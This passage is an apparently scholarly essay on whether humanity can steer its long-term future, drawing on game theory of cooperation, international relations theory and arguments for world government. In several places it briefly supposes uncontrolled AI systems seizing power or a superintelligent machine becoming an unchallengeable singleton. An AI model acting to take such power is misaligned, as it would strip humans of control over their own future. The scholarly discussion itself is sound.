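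We can't tell from either reason when the slack will end, and both allow for a good deal of human control today. If people today can ban a useful technology because they dislike it, they have more control than most of their ancestors had. They could lose that control to competition, even if nobody ever built a dangerous AI. So the theory of evolutionary futures gives some reason to doubt that humanity has no control to lose, though at first it seems to support that view.

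### Three conditions that might restrain competition

Assadi names three conditions, any of which might prevent an evolutionary future. One is a world government. With a monopoly on the legitimate use of force, it could forbid practices that give an advantage to whoever adopts them but lead to outcomes almost nobody wants. He imagines settlers spreading through space. Those who care only about claiming territory and copying themselves would outpace anyone who stopped to use their territory for something else, and might end up owning most of it. A world government could limit in advance how much each group may take, provided it could police such distances. It would also have to last, and Assadi notes that if it broke up after a million years, it would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth will support life.

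Strong multilateral coordination could have the same effect without a common ruler. Assadi takes his model from Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel Prize in economics for her work on how communities manage shared resources. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots, spaced so that boats did not interfere with each other. They drew lots for their starting places and then moved along one spot each day. Anyone who cheated would be in somebody else's spot, and that person had good reason to object, so the fishers could enforce the rules themselves.

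Rules between states are harder to enforce in this way. Alanya's fishers could see one another's boats, and a fisher who caught more than his share could not use the extra fish to conquer the others. A state that secretly breaks a ban on a weapon may gain the power to conquer its rivals. The fishers' success shows that coordination without a sovereign is possible, but not that it is possible where competition is most dangerous.

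The remaining condition, a strong defensive advantage, would make agreement unnecessary. If no group can overpower another, each can live as it likes and ignore its competitors. Assadi suggests that hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean were once in this position. Farmers took over the arable land of the major continents, but the most isolated islanders kept their way of life because no farmers could reach them until seafaring improved.

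This condition is much more demanding than the advantage of defence that Jervis described. Missile submarines may deter an attack for some decades, whereas Assadi needs a defence that later inventions will not overcome. Bostrom's 2004 paper helps to explain a further problem by distinguishing two ways of being outcompeted: a group can lose what it has, or keep it while its share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's income and survives partly because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. Its weapons protect what it holds, but they don't give it an equal say in what the rest of the world becomes. A defensive advantage might therefore let many groups choose their own small futures without anyone choosing the future of the world as a whole.

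### A minimum probability

Assadi turns the three conditions into a calculation. Anyone willing to put probabilities on them can work out a lower bound, or minimum, for the chance of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the other two)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of no world government is 0.5. If there is none, the chance that states also fail to coordinate strongly is 0.7. If both are missing, the chance that defence also lacks a strong advantage is 0.6. The lower bound is then 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.21. It is only a minimum because a condition can be present and still fail to help. For example, a world government might be too weak or careless to restrain competition.

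The calculation assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions are missing. Assadi's reason is that he cannot see how else humanity could avoid one. Someone who thought humanity would still have a one-in-three chance of choosing its future in that case could count only two-thirds of the 0.21, which lowers the bound to 0.14. Competition might also happen to produce the future that people would have chosen. Taken literally, Assadi's definition excludes that future from being evolutionary. In the interview, he explains that he cares mainly about whether choice is possible at all, so it makes sense to treat the figure as a minimum chance that humanity does not choose its future, whether or not it would like the result.

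The figure also leaves out the possibility that humans die out or uncontrolled AI systems seize power first. If the chance of one or the other were 0.2, again an invented number, the bound would fall to 0.21 × 0.8 = 0.168.

Assadi wants to show that only someone very confident that at least one condition will hold can be very confident that humanity will choose its future, though he does not argue for any particular estimate. A person can reach that confidence without being very confident in any single condition. Someone who gives each condition an 80% chance of holding, even if the earlier ones have failed, gets a bound of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. But that person has to believe that states will probably coordinate strongly even if they have failed to form a government, which structural realists would contest.

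### How much anyone can steer

Assadi concentrates on coordination and leaves aside whether people could ever know enough to choose the distant future. Robin Hanson (2014) doubts that people can coordinate well enough or know enough. His *Humanity Can't Steer Its Future Much* responds to an essay contest that asked how humanity should steer its future. He compares humanity to a swimmer clinging to a log in a wide, fast river at night, who should look for the rocks directly ahead and work out which places he can reach rather than wonder which river would be nicest. Hanson's reasons are that there is no world government, that organisations rarely plan more than a decade ahead, and that people coordinate less well over longer times and larger areas.

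Hanson goes further and claims that today's world is very nearly what it would have been if our distant ancestors had never tried to influence it. This is hard to test because nobody can rerun history without their efforts, and the answer depends on how much detail one cares about. Without the founders of Christianity and Islam, there would probably still be large religions, but billions of people would hold different beliefs and live by different rules. Even in the river comparison, a swimmer who did not choose the river can prevent a disaster by avoiding a rock, and for some purposes that may be all the control humanity needs.

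Cotton-Barratt and Douglas are more hopeful in *The Choice Transition*. They agree that forces nobody chose still shape most of the world. Individual wishes to eat meat, working through markets, have produced factory farms that many people find repugnant. Even laws and corporations, which people did choose, can be hard to adapt to new circumstances. But they think the obstacles to steering the future are a matter of degree, because humans already overcome each of them to some extent.

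They use the term Choice Transition for a shift to a world in which deliberate steering governs which new forces emerge. They expect it to happen if a powerful enough agent or coalition understands new forces well enough to shape them as they appear, cares significantly about long-term consequences, and can coordinate to carry out what it thinks good. Humanity as a whole falls far short on all three today. The change would probably be permanent, because whoever was steering could stop any new force that threatened their position. Biological evolution lacked this foresight when it produced humans, whose culture then overtook it as the main source of change.

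Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think a transition of this kind is very likely at some point, for some agent or agents. The agent could be a dictator or an AI system as easily as a broad coalition, so they do not assume the transition would be welcome. They also do not say that most people alive today would have any part in it.

Their view that humanity falls short only by degree bears on the objection that there is no control to lose, which treats control as something humanity either has or lacks. If humanity has a little control, it can lose it or gain more. Hanson differs from Cotton-Barratt and Douglas less over how well humans steer their future now than over whether they could learn to do it much better. The answer depends partly on how far states can cooperate without an authority above them.

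## The case that states can steer together without a sovereign

States often keep agreements that nobody could force them to keep. In the 1980s several American political scientists tried to explain this while keeping the realists' assumptions that states are selfish, that no authority enforces treaties, and that a state can often gain by cheating while others comply. They stressed that states deal with each other year after year, so a government that cheats has to think about how its partners will respond later.

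### When keeping a promise pays

Scholars who made this case used the prisoner's dilemma, a collective action problem with two players, as their basic model. Kenneth Oye (1985) tells the story behind the name in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. The police hold two suspects but can prove only a minor charge. If both keep quiet, both get a light sentence. If only one talks, he goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both talk, both get a moderate one. Each does better by talking, whatever the other does, so both talk and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

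Suppose two states have agreed to limit their missiles, and each year brings them one of the following payoffs, with state A's first:

| | B keeps the agreement | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call these payoffs *T* = 5 (the temptation to cheat), *R* = 3 (the reward for cooperating), *P* = 1 (the punishment when both cheat) and *S* = 0 (the sucker's payoff). In a single round, both states would cheat. But suppose the game has no known end, and each state keeps the agreement until the other cheats, then never cooperates again. Let δ (delta) be the weight a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. If δ is 0.9, 10 units next year are worth 9 now, because the government is impatient or thinks the relationship may end.

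A state that keeps the agreement receives *R* every year, which is worth *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − δ). A state that cheats receives *T* once and *P* every year after that, which is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With the payoffs above, this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Two selfish states can therefore keep the agreement without a sovereign if each values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. Political scientists call the influence of later rounds on present choices the shadow of the future.

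The calculation so far assumes that the other side notices cheating after one year. If it takes *k* years to notice, the cheat collects 5 units in each of them, and the same algebra gives δ^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). When *k* is three, δ must be at least the cube root of 0.5, or about 0.79. For a state whose δ is 0.7, keeping the agreement is worth 10 units, while cheating is worth about 7.3 if the other side notices after one year and about 12.1 if it notices after three.

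Permanent punishment is also risky, because one false alarm would end the agreement for good. *The evolution of cooperation* (Axelrod, 2006; first published in 1984) describes computer tournaments in which programs played the game against each other many times. The most successful was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It never cheats first, retaliates at once, and forgives as soon as the other player cooperates again. Because it forgives, the other player can cheat every other round, receiving 5 and 0 in turn, so steady cooperation is worthwhile only if δ is at least two-thirds.

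Axelrod's best-known example comes from the trenches of the First World War. Units that faced each other for weeks often held their fire as long as the other side did. Their generals disapproved and largely ended this by ordering raids. The soldiers had no common authority and were at war, yet they cooperated because they would face the same people the next day.

### When the future is not enough

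Repetition helps only if both sides can gain from cooperating. Oye cites the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that scholars who see a conflict should check whether the states had any common interest before asking why they failed to pursue it. If two governments both prefer an arms race to any treaty they could get, they will not agree to a treaty, however patient they are.

The game must also stay roughly the same from round to round. Oye points out that a surprise attack, when attack has the advantage, is more like a game that states play only once, because it changes what both sides can do afterwards. A state that has lost its army cannot retaliate next year. This is like making *k* infinite in the formula above, so no δ below 1 is high enough. Changes in military budgets are closer to the repeated game, since one year's increase rarely decides anything and a rival can match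 it.

States can sometimes turn one dangerous choice into many safer ones. Oye gives the example of exchanging a billion barrels of oil for thirty billion dollars. If the exchange happens all at once, whoever receives the other's share first has a strong reason to keep everything. If it happens through a series of small deliveries and payments, each side gains less by cheating and risks losing the remaining exchanges. Governments can disarm or withdraw troops in steps for the same reason.

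The formula leaves out a problem that arises in larger groups. In the earlier pollution example, each of ten states gained 7 units if all paid, 9 if it alone held back, and nothing if nobody paid. The threshold for δ is then only (9 − 7)/(9 − 0), or about 0.22, which looks easy to meet. But to punish one cheat, the other nine would have to stop paying too, and each would lose the 6 units it could still gain by continuing to pay. They would be tempted not to punish the cheat, and a state that foresaw this would cheat. Oye finds a similar difficulty in the alliances of 1914, when retaliating against one member meant retaliating against all.

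### What institutions do

Institutions can ease some of these problems even if they have no force of their own. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane asked how states could keep cooperating on trade, money and oil after the United States lost some of the economic dominance it had enjoyed since 1945. He accepted that American power had helped create the institutions for this cooperation. But he thought institutions were easier to maintain than to create, and that governments would keep them because they were useful.

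They are useful partly because they help states detect cheating. Rules make clear what counts as a violation, and inspections or published figures help show who has committed one. If better monitoring cuts the time needed to notice cheating from three years to one, the threshold for δ in the missile example falls from 0.79 to 0.5. The two states can then cooperate with less patience than they needed before, though they are just as selfish. Clear rules also prevent needless retaliation. During the Cold War, Japan and the members of NATO kept a common list of goods they would not sell to the Soviet Union. Oye notes that a country could export anything else without its allies treating the sale as a breach.

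Institutions also make bargaining easier, because governments do not have to arrange a meeting place, staff and procedure for every new problem. They also let governments link issues, so that a state that gives way on one gets something on another, or a state that cheats on one loses elsewhere. If a state that cheats on the missile agreement also loses some trade, lowering *P* from 1 to −1, the threshold falls from 0.5 to (5 − 3)/(5 + 1), or about 0.33. The political scientist Lisa Martin found this kind of linkage during the Falklands War of 1982, when Britain kept most of its European Community partners behind sanctions on Argentina partly by tying the question to other Community business.

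Setting up the institution is also a collective action problem. Oye acknowledges that creating and running one can take an extraordinary degree of cooperation, so institutions may be hardest to build where states need them most. Governments may also struggle to carry out the threats that cooperation depends on. For instance, arms makers and military planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even if a rival has cancelled its own.

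### Why rational states may still fail to agree

War is harder to explain if selfish states can cooperate. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that because both sides lose something by fighting, they would do better to agree on the likely result without a war. Suppose A and B both claim territory worth 100 units. A would have a 75% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. War is then worth 65 to A and 15 to B, so any division that gives A between 65 and 85 is better for both. Anarchy explains why nobody stops them from fighting, but it doesn't explain why they fail to agree on such a division.

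Fearon finds two main obstacles. One is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and may gain by misrepresenting it. If B wrongly believes that it has an even chance of winning, it expects a war to be worth 40. A expects 65, so no division of 100 can give both what they expect from fighting. A could tell B how strong it is, but B has little reason to believe A, because a weak state would say the same to get a better deal.

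The other obstacle is a commitment problem, which can lead to war even when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose the territory yields 100 units this year and another 100 next year, and the winner of a war now would keep both. Fighting now is worth 140 to A and 40 to B. Both would rather split each year's yield 75 to 25, which would give them 150 and 50. But B is growing, and by next year it will have a 90% chance of winning a war. It could then expect 80 units from fighting, so it would insist on at least that much and leave A no more than 20. Even if B gave A everything this year, A would get at most 120, which is less than the 140 it expects from fighting now. B would gladly promise not to use its future strength, but it has no way to guarantee that it would keep the promise.

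Tit for tat cannot solve this problem, because by the time B breaks its promise, A is too weak to punish it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both obstacles to a race for superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans. It argues that they create a significant risk of war before any state builds superintelligence, and puts more weight on the commitment problem.

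Fearon also considers disputes over things that states cannot divide, such as a throne, but he thinks governments could usually take turns, draw lots or offer something else in return. Powell (2006) argues that these disputes are commitment problems too. Drawing lots for a throne would avoid a war only if the loser accepted the result.

### The drawback of a long future

In the repeated game, states are more likely to cooperate if they care about the future. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that caring about the future makes states more likely to keep an agreement, but not necessarily more likely to reach one. There are nearly always several possible agreements, and states disagree about which is best. The longer they expect an agreement to last, the more reason they have to hold out for better terms.

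He models this as a war of attrition, in which two states each wait for the other to give in. Suppose they are choosing between two trade deals. Compared with no deal, each state would gain 6 units a year from the deal it prefers and 5 from the other. If both hold out, the average wait in the slowest equilibrium is 1/(10*r) years, where *r* is the rate at which they discount the future. At 10% a year they wait one year on average, but at 1% they wait ten. A patient state gains more from better terms because it cares more about distant years, and it loses less by waiting.

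Fearon's model allows only two possible deals, but real governments can often agree on something in between. Fearon accepts that bargaining theory makes no clear prediction about what happens when they can. Even in his model, one side may give way immediately, so he predicts long standoffs in only some cases.

Fearon's main example is the arms race of the 1950s. The United States and the Soviet Union expected to face each other for many years, so the theory of repeated games suggests that they should have tried to cooperate. Monitoring was difficult because the Soviet government suspected that inspectors would be spies. When an American envoy denied this, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev replied, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." But better monitoring might not have been enough. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy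 could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon takes this as evidence that Dulles was willing to bear the cost of the arms race because he expected better terms later.

### A society of states

These models take what states want as given. Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar who taught at Oxford, thought rules and shared practices mattered too. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), he distinguished a system of states, whose members merely have to take account of each other, from a society of states, whose members recognise some common interests and accept common rules. The states in a society also share institutions, by which Bull mostly meant established practices such as diplomacy, international law and the balance of power. He even included war, since states sometimes fight to uphold the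 rules.

In Bull's account, order begins with a few things that every society needs: some limit on violence, some confidence that others will keep their promises, and some stability in who owns what. Each state wants these things for itself, so states have a common interest in them. That interest alone doesn't establish how states should behave, so they develop rules and, because there is no world government, rely on shared practices to uphold them.

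Diplomatic immunity is a good example. Governments protect foreign diplomats partly because their own diplomats are equally exposed abroad, which Axelrod's theory could explain. But states also treat immunity as a rule that binds everyone, so even governments with no stake in a particular case may object to a breach. When Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage in 1979, the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, voted unanimously to call for their release.

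Bull thought the struggle for power was always present alongside this society. The society's rules serve mainly to preserve states and their independence. They can keep some order among governments without giving the world any particular direction.

In *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), Alexander Wendt argued, against Waltz, that anarchy leads to self-help only if states have already learned to see each other as rivals. Two states meeting for the first time would have little reason to assume the worst. One makes a gesture, the other interprets it and responds, and each exchange changes what they expect. After many exchanges they come to see each other as friends or enemies, and this shapes what they think their interests are. Wendt pointed out that British missiles did not mean the same to the United States as Soviet missiles did.

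Wendt's account resembles the repeated game, except that the payoffs can change. In Axelrod's model they stay the same, and a state that cooperates would still cheat if it could get away with it. In Wendt's account, a state that comes to care about another may no longer want the extra 2 units it could get by cheating, and then the dilemma disappears.

Wendt's main example of such a change is the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev. Its leaders questioned their belief that conflict with capitalist states was inevitable, and then made concessions that were hard to dismiss as tricks, such as withdrawing from Afghanistan and accepting larger arms cuts than the West did. But the country was also struggling to pay for the arms race, much as Dulles had predicted, so it's hard to say how much of the change came from new ideas.

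Wendt concedes that a single aggressive state can force the others back into self-help, which realists see as a serious weakness in his argument. John Mearsheimer asked why rivalry has dominated world politics for so many centuries if states could have made something else of anarchy. Wendt can answer that old habits are hard to change. If so, earlier generations made anarchy what it is, and people today have only limited freedom to change it. Wendt later argued that the process would end in a world state.

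### Can states do what villagers do?

Some of the best evidence that people can cooperate without a ruler comes from communities much smaller than states. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) showed that people who share a pasture or fishery often manage it by rules they make themselves, as the fishers of Alanya did. Many economists had thought that users would ruin such a resource unless a government took charge or someone divided it into private property. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the common pasture in summer than he could feed through the winter. The rule was easy to check because cows are easy to count.

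Ostrom also studied communities that failed. The successful ones usually had clear limits on who could use the resource. The users usually helped write the rules, and either did the monitoring themselves or could hold the monitors to account. Penalties started small and grew if someone kept cheating. These penalties are far gentler than the permanent punishment in the model, so one mistake is much less likely to destroy the arrangement.

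There are fewer states than farmers sharing some of the irrigation systems Ostrom described, so the number of participants cannot be the whole problem. But villagers know their neighbours and often expect their grandchildren to live side by side. Many of these communities also lived under a government that recognised their right to make rules. In a 1999 *Science* article, Ostrom and four colleagues pointed out further difficulties with global commons. Cultures differ more, change comes faster, and a rule usually applies to a state only if that state consents. People also have only one planet to experiment with, whereas a village that gets its rules wrong can learn from other villages.

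### Do institutions make any difference?

In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) argued that institutions have little effect of their own. In his view, powerful states create them to serve their interests and ignore them when those interests change. He thought the balance of power between the two superpowers had kept the peace in Cold War Europe, and that NATO mainly reflected that balance. He also objected that institutionalists had concentrated on economics, where a state that trusts the wrong partner loses money, rather than on military affairs, where it may lose its independence.

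Keohane and Martin (1995) asked why major states invest so much in institutions if institutions make no difference. Mearsheimer's explanation was that American policymakers dislike realism and so prefer the institutionalists' view. Ruggie replied that after the Second World War, American policymakers had institutional aims for the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and realists consistently opposed those aims. This suggests that realists at the time thought the choice mattered. But governments can be wrong about what is useful, so the money and effort they spend are only indirect evidence that institutions work.

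Keohane and Martin agreed that institutions reflect the interests of powerful states but denied that this makes institutions ineffective. They argued that institutions can also reduce worries about relative gains by showing who benefits from an agreement. The missile example supports their general point, since quicker detection made cooperation possible there without changing either state's power.

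It is much harder to measure how often this happens. States comply with most of their treaties, but George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that this may be because they sign treaties that require little of them. Fearon sees a similar bias in studies of negotiations. Governments seldom bargain seriously unless they think they could enforce the result, so a scholar who looks only at serious negotiations will find few that failed because governments feared cheating. He suggests studying a whole subject, such as arms control, over many years, including periods without negotiations.

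Mearsheimer's argument is therefore more convincing for military affairs than for trade. Arms control falls in between, because the danger depends on how much a violator could gain before others noticed.

### What kind of control cooperation can provide

The theory of repeated games shows that cooperation can last, but not that states will cooperate. Mutual cheating can last just as well, since neither state gains by keeping an agreement that it expects the other to break. Which one happens depends on what the states expect of each other, and past conflicts or a lucky precedent may shape those expectations more than anyone's choice does. Cooperation among some states can also harm everyone else. Oye notes that in the 1930s, countries opened trade within exclusive blocs at the expense of outsiders.

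The case for cooperation is strongest when control means preventing disaster. If nearly all states want to avoid the same disaster, they have less to bargain over than if they were choosing a common goal, though they may still argue about how to divide the burden. They need to notice violations while they can still respond, but they don't need to like or trust each other.

Cooperation can also give states some control as choice, because a compromise that they agree on and carry out is still a choice. This refutes premise 5 of the objection for some problems, but not for the long-run future as a whole. Agreements usually cover one subject at a time, and states can keep competing over whatever is left out. If Fearon is right, an agreement meant to settle humanity's course for good would also be exceptionally hard to reach, because every state would have to live with the terms indefinitely and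 would have good reason to hold out for better ones.

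## The case that only a world government could give humanity control

Advocates of world government doubt that agreements between states can ever be secure enough, because the strongest states can always leave them. They think humanity needs an authority that no state can defy. Some want it only to prevent nuclear war, while others hope it would let humanity choose its own future. Many of their arguments start from Hobbes, although he did not think states needed a sovereign above them.

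### From Hobbes to the nuclear bomb

Hobbes's argument for government depends on people being easy to kill. Even a weak person can kill a strong one, by surprise or with the help of friends, so everyone gains from obeying a power that protects them all. States are much harder to destroy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), Hobbes thought rivalry between states did not bring individuals the misery of the state of nature, because each state protected its subjects' work. A farmer could expect to harvest his crop even if his king was on bad terms with a neighboring king.

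John Herz, who had named the security dilemma, argued in 1957 that modern weapons were ending states' ability to protect their people. Castles and town walls had kept people safe until gunpowder made them useless. They were replaced by larger territorial states, which could keep most of their people away from the fighting by defending their borders. Bombers and missiles could now fly over those borders, and with nuclear weapons they could destroy a whole country in a day. Daniel Deudney, an American political scientist, later compared states before nuclear weapons to billiard balls and states since then to eggs. If states are now as easy to destroy as people are to kill, Hobbes's reason for exempting them no longer holds.

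Hans Morgenthau, the most influential American realist before Waltz, came to a similar view because a state's first duty is to protect its citizens' lives, and no state could do that in an all-out nuclear war. Campbell Craig, a scholar of international relations, recounts in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) that Morgenthau and the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr concluded around 1960 that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary. Neither could say how to create one when the United States and the Soviet Union would never agree to it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had once proposed doing so by waging war on the Soviet Union.

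Morgenthau's doubts about a world state did not depend on the Cold War. He argued in *Politics Among Nations* (1948) that no government can keep the peace by force alone. Its people must also expect some justice from it and feel more loyalty to the whole society than to any part of it. He thought Americans had been a community before they had a state. The world had no such community, and without one a world state would be "a totalitarian monster resting on feet of clay". He hoped that United Nations agencies such as UNESCO, which promotes education and culture, might slowly help to build one, but that could take generations, and nuclear weapons already existed.

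Craig made this tension the subject of *Glimmer of a New Leviathan* (2003), a study of Niebuhr, Morgenthau and Waltz. According to the World Government Research Network's annotated bibliography, *New and Notable Publications*, Craig argues that these realists saw, or should have seen, the importance of moving towards a world state that could control nuclear weapons. Craig himself concludes that deterrence must eventually fail.

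Whether he is right depends on whether the risk of nuclear war falls over time. If the risk is 1% every year, the chance of at least one war is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, within a century and about 95% within three. But if governments halved the yearly risk every decade, the total chance would never exceed about 18%, however long they kept their weapons. Waltz, who credited nuclear weapons with keeping the peace, could hope for something like this. Craig thinks it unwise to count on it, because a warning system may fail or a leader may panic in any future crisis. He points out that the superpowers came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, even though in his view the dispute threatened neither side's basic security.

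### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, concludes that fear alone will not produce a world state, even if everyone would be safer under one. He notes that Hobbes was defending governments that already existed. People who live under a state can trust it to punish anyone who attacks them. States that want to create a world state face a commitment problem, because they would have to give up their power to fight before they could be sure that the others would do the same. Nuclear states can also rely on deterrence, which Hobbes's individuals could not.

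Wendt adds another motive, the desire for recognition, which he takes from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. To recognise someone is to accept that they matter and that you may not treat them however you like. People sometimes want this enough to die for it, as in revolutions. Those who don't get it tend to resist, so unequal arrangements are hard to maintain. These arrangements also fail to satisfy those on top, because a master cannot get much from the respect of slaves he thinks are worthless. Only recognition between equals is stable in the long run, and Wendt expects people who recognise each other in this way to start thinking of themselves as one group.

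Hegel thought the process ended with separate states. Wendt thinks it will go further, because rivalry between states keeps making weapons more destructive, and this raises the cost of seeking recognition by force. He describes five stages:

| Stage | What states accept | Why it does or doesn't last |
|---|---|---|
| **System of states** | Nothing. They treat each other as enemies. | Conquered peoples rebel, and equal rivals wear each other out. |
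| **Society of states** | Each other's sovereignty, though they may still fight limited wars. | Wars become more costly, and people resent dying in them when nobody threatens their state's existence. |
| **World society** | A duty to settle disputes peacefully. | Nobody has to help the victim if one state attacks another. |
| **Collective security** | A duty to defend each other. | Any state can still leave and rearm. |
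| **World state** | A common authority whose decisions about force are binding. | It can last, because everyone has recognition that the law will enforce. |

Wendt defines a world state as an organisation with a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Countries could keep their own armies and run their own economies and local politics, as long as they obeyed the common authority on the use of force. He suggests that a completed European Union, extended to the whole world, would qualify. He guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years, though his argument doesn't depend on the date.

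The great powers are the biggest obstacle to a world government, because they can mostly protect themselves and have the most to give up. Wendt argues that destructive weapons will spread, so weaker states and groups, such as North Korea and al-Qaeda, will increasingly be able to threaten them. He thinks a rational great power would eventually prefer binding law to a growing number of such threats. But a great power can also try to disarm its challengers or defend itself against them, as the United States has done with both North Korea and al-Qaeda.

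Wendt calls a world state inevitable, which is a strong claim for any political forecast. He compares the international system to an embryo, and argues that it will develop into a world state just as a puppy becomes a dog unless disease or an accident kills it first. He accepts that a plague or an asteroid could prevent this, and that the process may go backwards for a while. But biologists know how puppies develop because they have watched many of them grow up, and there is only one international system to observe. His main historical evidence is an estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. The number rose again in the twentieth century as empires broke up. Wendt counts this as progress too, since people will not willingly join a larger union until others have recognised them. It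 is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory if both mergers and break-ups support it.

Vaughn Shannon objected in *Wendt's violation of the constructivist project* (2005) that Wendt had abandoned his own best insight, that anarchy is what states make of it. If that is so, states can choose whether to create a world state. Wendt expects future wars to push people towards a common state. Deudney is less confident because he fears that a nuclear war could end the process.

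### The singleton and the semi-anarchic default condition

A world state could be a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, describes as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine might qualify. Even a moral code could be a singleton if nearly everyone followed and enforced it, and if it was detailed enough to coordinate their actions. But a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

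All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that one will eventually form. He points out that people have organised themselves on ever larger scales, from hunting bands to nation states, and that better surveillance may make central control easier. He also mentions that one group could gain a decisive lead through AI. He does not assume that the result would be good.

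Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason to want stronger global authority despite that risk. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world economic output of more than half for over a decade.

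The semi-anarchic default condition has three components:

1. **Limited capacity for preventive policing.** States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that almost everyone strongly opposes.
2. **Limited capacity for global governance.** States cannot be relied on to solve global coordination problems.
3. **Diverse motivations.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

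The first component has little to do with anarchy between states. Suppose anyone could make a bomb that destroys a city, and one person in ten million wanted to use it. That would be about 800 people worldwide, and police who stopped 99% of them would still miss eight. A world government with ordinary police could not stop them all. Global governance would help more with other black balls, such as a weapon that gives a large advantage to whichever state strikes first.

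Bostrom argues that surviving black balls in general would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance. For some inventions, this would mean monitoring everyone in real time, perhaps starting before the invention exists. Narrower measures could help with particular dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that biologists would not need their own machines. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is more sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

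### Is the era of anarchy likely to end?

Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden, expect a "world system of governance" to emerge. They define this as a system that would significantly reduce the risk of war between states, settle disputes with an authority that people see as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. It could be a world state or a close union of states without a monopoly on force.

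Scholars in each of the main schools of international relations have described a route to world government. Some realists expect nuclear weapons to push states towards a common authority. Wendt, a constructivist who stresses ideas and identities, expects the struggle for recognition to push them the same way. Liberals expect trade, institutions and democracy to bind states together until war is almost impossible.

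If they are right, humanity may have a much longer future. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at about one in six. If the risk stayed that high, it would reach 84% over a thousand years, and humanity would survive about 500 more years on average. If a system of governance instead cut the risk to one in a thousand per century after the first two centuries, to use invented figures, the average would rise to about 70,000 years. Jebari and Adler use their forecast to defend the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk of extinction is unusually high now but will fall permanently if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Preventing extinction today would then be far more valuable, because it would protect a much longer future.

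David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the hypothesis, considers whether unity would give leaders a stronger incentive to prevent extinction. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so a government responsible for everyone would have roughly twenty times as much reason to act. Thorstad thinks that increase is too small to reassure anyone who believes the risk is high. Jebari and Adler reply that the main benefit would come from ending wars and arms races, whatever the leaders cared about. This is a good answer for dangers caused by rivalry between states, but it gives less reason to think a world system would stop a lone terrorist or a laboratory accident.

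The forecast is harder to defend. Waltz and Mearsheimer are realists too, and they expect anarchy to last. Jebari and Adler cite the growth of international institutions and trade as evidence that a world system could arrive within centuries rather than millennia. Trade rose from about 25% of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022, but it had also grown enormously in the decades before 1914, and that did not prevent the First World War. The forecast need not be certain to matter, because a fair chance that humanity will one day unite means it has a real potential for control, which misaligned AI might destroy.

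### Despotism, civil war and the case for separate states

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant wrote that a world government would be a "soulless despotism" and would eventually collapse into anarchy, because laws lose their force as a government extends its range. Koenig-Archibugi notes in *The controversial case for a world government* that Kant thought reason demanded a world republic but settled for what he called a "negative surrogate", a voluntary association of free states with no power to coerce them.

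Despotism would be worse in a world state because there would be nobody outside it to end it. People can flee a dictatorship today, foreign rivals can defeat it, and the example of freer countries can encourage its subjects to change it. Bostrom points out that none of these checks would work against a bad singleton, and that surveillance and mind control might allow it to last forever.

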